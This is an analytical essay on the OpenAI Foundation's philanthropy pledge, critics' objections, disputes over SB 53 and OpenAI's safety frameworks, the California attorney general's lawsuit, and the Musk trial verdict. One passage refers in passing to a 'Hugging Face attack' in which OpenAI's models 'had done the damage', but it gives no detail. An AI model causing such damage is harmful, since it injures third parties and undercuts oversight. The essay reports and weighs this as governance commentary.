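The second standard hardly matters for some charities. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, testified as an expert at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that for-profit affiliates were "pretty much the norm" among large nonprofits, KTVU reported. One of his examples was Paul Newman's pasta sauce business, which gives its profits to charity. The sauce itself doesn't have to benefit all of humanity, so it is enough that it is decent and the money goes to good causes. Hemel also cited Mozilla, which is closer to OpenAI. Mozilla makes the Firefox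 browser to help keep the internet open, so a browser that worked against that aim would be a failure however much it earned.

Commentators often apply one standard without mentioning the other. In January 2026, Don Howard called the early grants embarrassingly small, and the day after the pledge, David Manheim demanded much faster spending. Both were mainly judging the charity. Musk and the Midas Project mainly judge what the company does. Not For Private Gain applied both standards in September 2026 and saw progress on philanthropy, though perhaps slow, but warning signs in the Foundation's oversight of the company.

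### The case that grants are part of the mission

OpenAI claims to meet both standards. In the note announcing the pledge, Taylor called the mission "a multi-faceted endeavor". He wrote that AI was already changing how people work, learn and get care, and that he expected it to bring faster medical breakthroughs and better public services. On this view, the company serves the mission by building useful AI, and the Foundation serves it by spreading the benefits and preparing for the harms.

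OpenAI (2025) made a similar case to California's attorney general in May 2025, ten months before the pledge. Its lawyers wrote that the new structure would give the nonprofit money and technology for programs that spread AI's benefits across many communities, and that this was consistent with its mission.

It is reasonable to read the mission as including giving money away. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and nothing in that wording limits OpenAI to building AI. Markets alone probably won't ensure that everyone benefits. The hepatitis C project is a good example, because nobody makes much money by looking for untreated patients.

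Some of the grants fit the mission better than others. A searchable archive of jazz concerts, for example, has little to do with AGI. Most of the recipients named so far are American, while the mission is to benefit everyone. The medical datasets fit that aim better because scientists anywhere can use them.

The mission is also so broad that almost any AI company could adopt it. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of corporate structure for the AI Now Institute, points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they intend to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind can claim much the same purpose as OpenAI without a charity in control, so the purpose alone does little to define what OpenAI owes the public. It is easier to hold OpenAI to its more specific promises, such as the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI.

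The argument over OpenAI's purpose continued after the pledge, and jury selection in Musk's lawsuit began a month later. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), published two days after the pledge, prematurely said that the recapitalization had "effectively closed" the chapter in which Musk and others accused OpenAI of drifting from its mission. Beaty was more careful, calling the pledge a major development in OpenAI's philanthropy but setting it beside public worries about electricity costs, chatbots and mental health, and the use of AI in war.

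### Corporate philanthropy under another name

Two months before the pledge, Catherine Bracy charged that the Foundation is a corporate responsibility program no matter how much it spends. She also made a testable prediction that it will never fund a threat to the company.

The best evidence against her view so far is a $450,000 grant to one of OpenAI's critics. In December 2025 the Foundation selected PICO California, a network of faith and community organizers that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. PICO's executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the application was fairly light and that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard rules for US charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep urging the Foundation to give more.

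A public relations department might not have chosen PICO, but it might also have seen the benefit of giving money to a critic, and a request for bigger grants doesn't threaten the company's business. A harder test would be a large grant to a laboratory that publishes the failures of OpenAI's models, or to a group campaigning for a law that would delay the company's products. The Foundation has promised to pay for independent testing but has not named the recipients, so Bracy's prediction has not yet been disproved.

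Other critics used the term "grantwashing" for grants that make a company look responsible without addressing the largest risks. They were responding to OpenAI's $2 million program for research on AI's harms, introduced in late 2025, so this criticism wasn't about the pledge either. They complained that the grants were small and could create conflicts of interest for researchers and discourage independent work.

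The pledge is 500 times as large as that program, which weakens the complaint about size. But it may strengthen the complaint about independence, especially if the Foundation becomes the main funder of research on AI's harms.

Journalism shows how this can become a problem even when nobody attaches conditions, because newsrooms that take OpenAI's money also have to report on the company. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, estimated in October that OpenAI had given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, has long resisted calls to vet donors for their politics or business practices. He didn't object to how newsrooms were using OpenAI's money, but he still thought they should be wary of it.

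Tofel calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and counts the People-First AI Fund among the company's gifts, but the Foundation pays for that fund. If someone with his experience treats the two as one donor, many other people will too, and the company will get credit for the Foundation's grants. This supports Bracy's point, even if nobody planned it.

The grants still have value. A patient cured of hepatitis C benefits just as much if the grant also improves OpenAI's reputation. Bracy's objection matters more for the Foundation's other job, overseeing OpenAI, because a corporate giving program would not stop its own company from releasing a product.

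### The subpoenas

OpenAI's treatment of some critics has made nonprofits more suspicious of it. While defending itself against Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of Eyes on OpenAI such as the San Francisco Foundation. The Chronicle reported in January 2026 that OpenAI wanted the nonprofits' internal communications about their organizing and funding, and was looking for ties to Musk.

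OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask who funded the campaign against its restructuring. Musk owned a competitor, and evidence that he had secretly paid for the campaign might have helped OpenAI's defense. But the subpoenas also demanded communications about organizing, which went well beyond asking who paid. Advocates saw the subpoenas as intimidation and thought OpenAI was trying to damage their credibility by hinting at links to Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's own Nonprofit Commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

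The subpoenas came before the pledge, and membership in the coalition didn't rule out funding, since PICO received a grant. Still, any nonprofit that hopes for a grant now knows that opposing OpenAI can lead to a subpoena. A charity that wants to benefit everyone needs outsiders to tell it when it is going wrong, so scaring them is a bad idea even if every subpoena was lawful.

Ross did not think OpenAI was merely pretending to care about its mission. He told the Chronicle that inside the company "you can see there's this epic struggle between mission and profit". He expected the outcome to decide whether OpenAI's philanthropy served the public or came second to commercial goals. Ross had seen more of OpenAI than most of its critics have, though his commission disbanded after its July 2025 report, eight months before the pledge.

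### What the company does

The Midas Project doubts that the Foundation properly scrutinizes the company's safety or its own grants. Its most specific allegations concern SB 53, a California law that can penalize AI developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks.

In February 2026, before the pledge, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It argued that OpenAI had left out safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said it needed the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one couldn't.

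OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". The timing was also awkward, because OpenAI clarified the safety rule in the safety report for the model it was releasing.

In September, the group made another allegation, about the Astra models. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That claim should be easier to settle than a dispute about wording. Both complaints are allegations by a watchdog, and neither proves that OpenAI broke the law.

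Not For Private Gain noticed a related problem in the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of capability in certain areas, but the newer document doesn't. The older framework also provides for outside evaluations, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" obtain outside input. Breaking the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, so OpenAI left some of its strongest promises out of the document that the state can most easily enforce.

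Critics also cite OpenAI's lobbying on AI laws. OpenAI's public policy agenda, published in June, begins with the mission and says the same five principles guide how the company builds AI and engages in politics (OpenAI, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. The request is better evidence of good faith than a list of principles, because a stricter law would bind OpenAI too. But OpenAI made it only after its models had done the damage, and it can afford audits more easily than smaller competitors.

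The letter to the governor appears in *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. The campaigners seem to belong to Eyes on OpenAI, since they describe its May 2026 letter to the attorney general as their own. The Nonprofit Commission had wanted an independent report card, but the campaigners wrote that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits, so their low marks are unsurprising.

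Some of their evidence is still worth taking seriously. They say that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, including its Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face attack. The number of closed teams doesn't prove much, since a company can close a team and keep its members on the same problems. Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, was also more reassuring in court in May, when he testified that about 200 people worked on safety and that he had not seen OpenAI put profit first. But he spoke two months before the attack and was partly judging his own work.

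The report card also describes business dealings that could enrich OpenAI's leaders. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held shares. The contract may have been good for OpenAI, and the three may have stayed out of the decision. But if private interests influenced the decision, the Foundation's grants would not make up for that.

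OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon raises a different difficulty, because reasonable people disagree about whether helping one country's armed forces can benefit all of humanity. People who think US military strength prevents wars may say it can, but those who expect AI to make killing easier will probably disagree. If the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract, publishing its reasons would answer critics better than another grant for Alzheimer's research would.

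California Attorney General Rob Bonta has become more critical of OpenAI. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety. Thirteen months later, he sued both the Foundation and the company. He accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and called it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

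The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly put growth ahead of safety, which OpenAI can still contest. The complaint relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than on charity law, so a win for the state wouldn't establish that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. But the attorney general negotiated the safety concessions himself and evidently doesn't think they were enough, because he is now suing the charity that was supposed to restrain the company.

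### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued in 2024, two years before the pledge, claiming that OpenAI had drifted from its mission. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives money for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept gains they should in fairness give up. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them.

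Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Musk had accepted the idea of a for-profit subsidiary that supported the nonprofit. Molo compared OpenAI to a university endowment, whose managers could earn more at a hedge fund but stay partly to serve the university. He said OpenAI had done the opposite, using a nonprofit's assets to make its employees and Microsoft rich.

Musk had more trouble saying when a permissible subsidiary had become a betrayal. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt reminded him of his earlier testimony that OpenAI was keeping its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk answered that it depended on how high the cap was, and that with a "super high" one OpenAI was really a for-profit (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). That is a fair point about a cap of 100 times the investment, but OpenAI announced that cap in 2019, five years before he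 sued.

Musk sought up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He also wanted OpenAI to lose its for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. If the company had paid the Foundation the full $134 billion, the Foundation would have gained about a hundred times the pledge, even after bearing about $30 billion of the cost through its own shares. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers to either proceed on the understanding that he would receive the money himself or drop the case. When Molo told the jury in his closing argument that "we are not asking for money", she rebuked him and instructed the jurors that Musk was seeking damages.

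OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers said that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, that he had wanted a for-profit company under his own control in 2017, and that he was now trying to hold back a competitor of his own company, xAI. They also pointed out that he had set up xAI as a for-profit, which hurt his credibility but didn't show that he was wrong about what a charity owes its donors.

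The Foundation's wealth was an important part of the defense. When Savitt asked Altman about the accusation of stealing a charity, Altman replied that he and his colleagues had created one of the largest charities in the world. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called the Foundation "probably the best-resourced non-profit in the world". She told the jurors that it had roughly $200 billion and that two attorneys general were overseeing how it used the money to help AGI turn out well.

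This is a strong reply to the claim that Altman left the charity with nothing, but a less convincing one to the charge that the charity's purpose was betrayed. If a museum's trustees sold all its paintings at an excellent price and spent the money on scholarships, the result would be a rich charity but no longer a museum. OpenAI has to answer that its nonprofit still controls the laboratory, and the strength of that answer depends on how well the control works.

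### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. She said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

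The time limits were two or three years, depending on the claim. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk happened before the cutoff date for each count. The American Bazaar reported those dates as 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two dates are three and two years before Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024.

Once the jurors had accepted this argument, they did not need to decide anything else. The Decoder reported that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing. The jury never decided whether Altman promised Musk not to convert OpenAI to a for-profit, although the judge had said at a hearing that January that a jury must decide this, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

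The verdict therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI stayed true to its mission. Also, a harm that occurred before August 2022 can't have been the 2025 recapitalization or anything the Foundation has done with its money since.

The court said even less about whether OpenAI's products serve humanity. When the lawyers argued over how much witnesses could say about AI's dangers, Gonzalez Rogers told them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

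Unless a higher court overturns it, the verdict spares OpenAI from paying damages, losing its leaders or restructuring again. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. He called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and warned that it would set a precedent for looting charities.

He has a point about the technicality, since the jury did not rule on his accusations. But his warning is exaggerated. A finding that one donor sued too late doesn't permit anyone to loot a charity, and attorneys general can still enforce a charity's purpose. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, had made a better version of the argument in January. Aguilar feared that if OpenAI converted without meaningful accountability, founders would learn to treat nonprofit status as a "temporary convenience" that attracts talent and trust until they can cash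 out.

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, another group of critics, wants to undo the conversion entirely. Opponents also proposed a California ballot measure, but it did not reverse the recapitalization. The public benefit corporation still existed when the state sued it in November 2026, after that month's election.

Reversing the deal now could restore the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps and its closer control of the business. But unless the Foundation could also keep its shares, it would lose the assets it is counting on to pay for its grants, and these critics need to address that loss.
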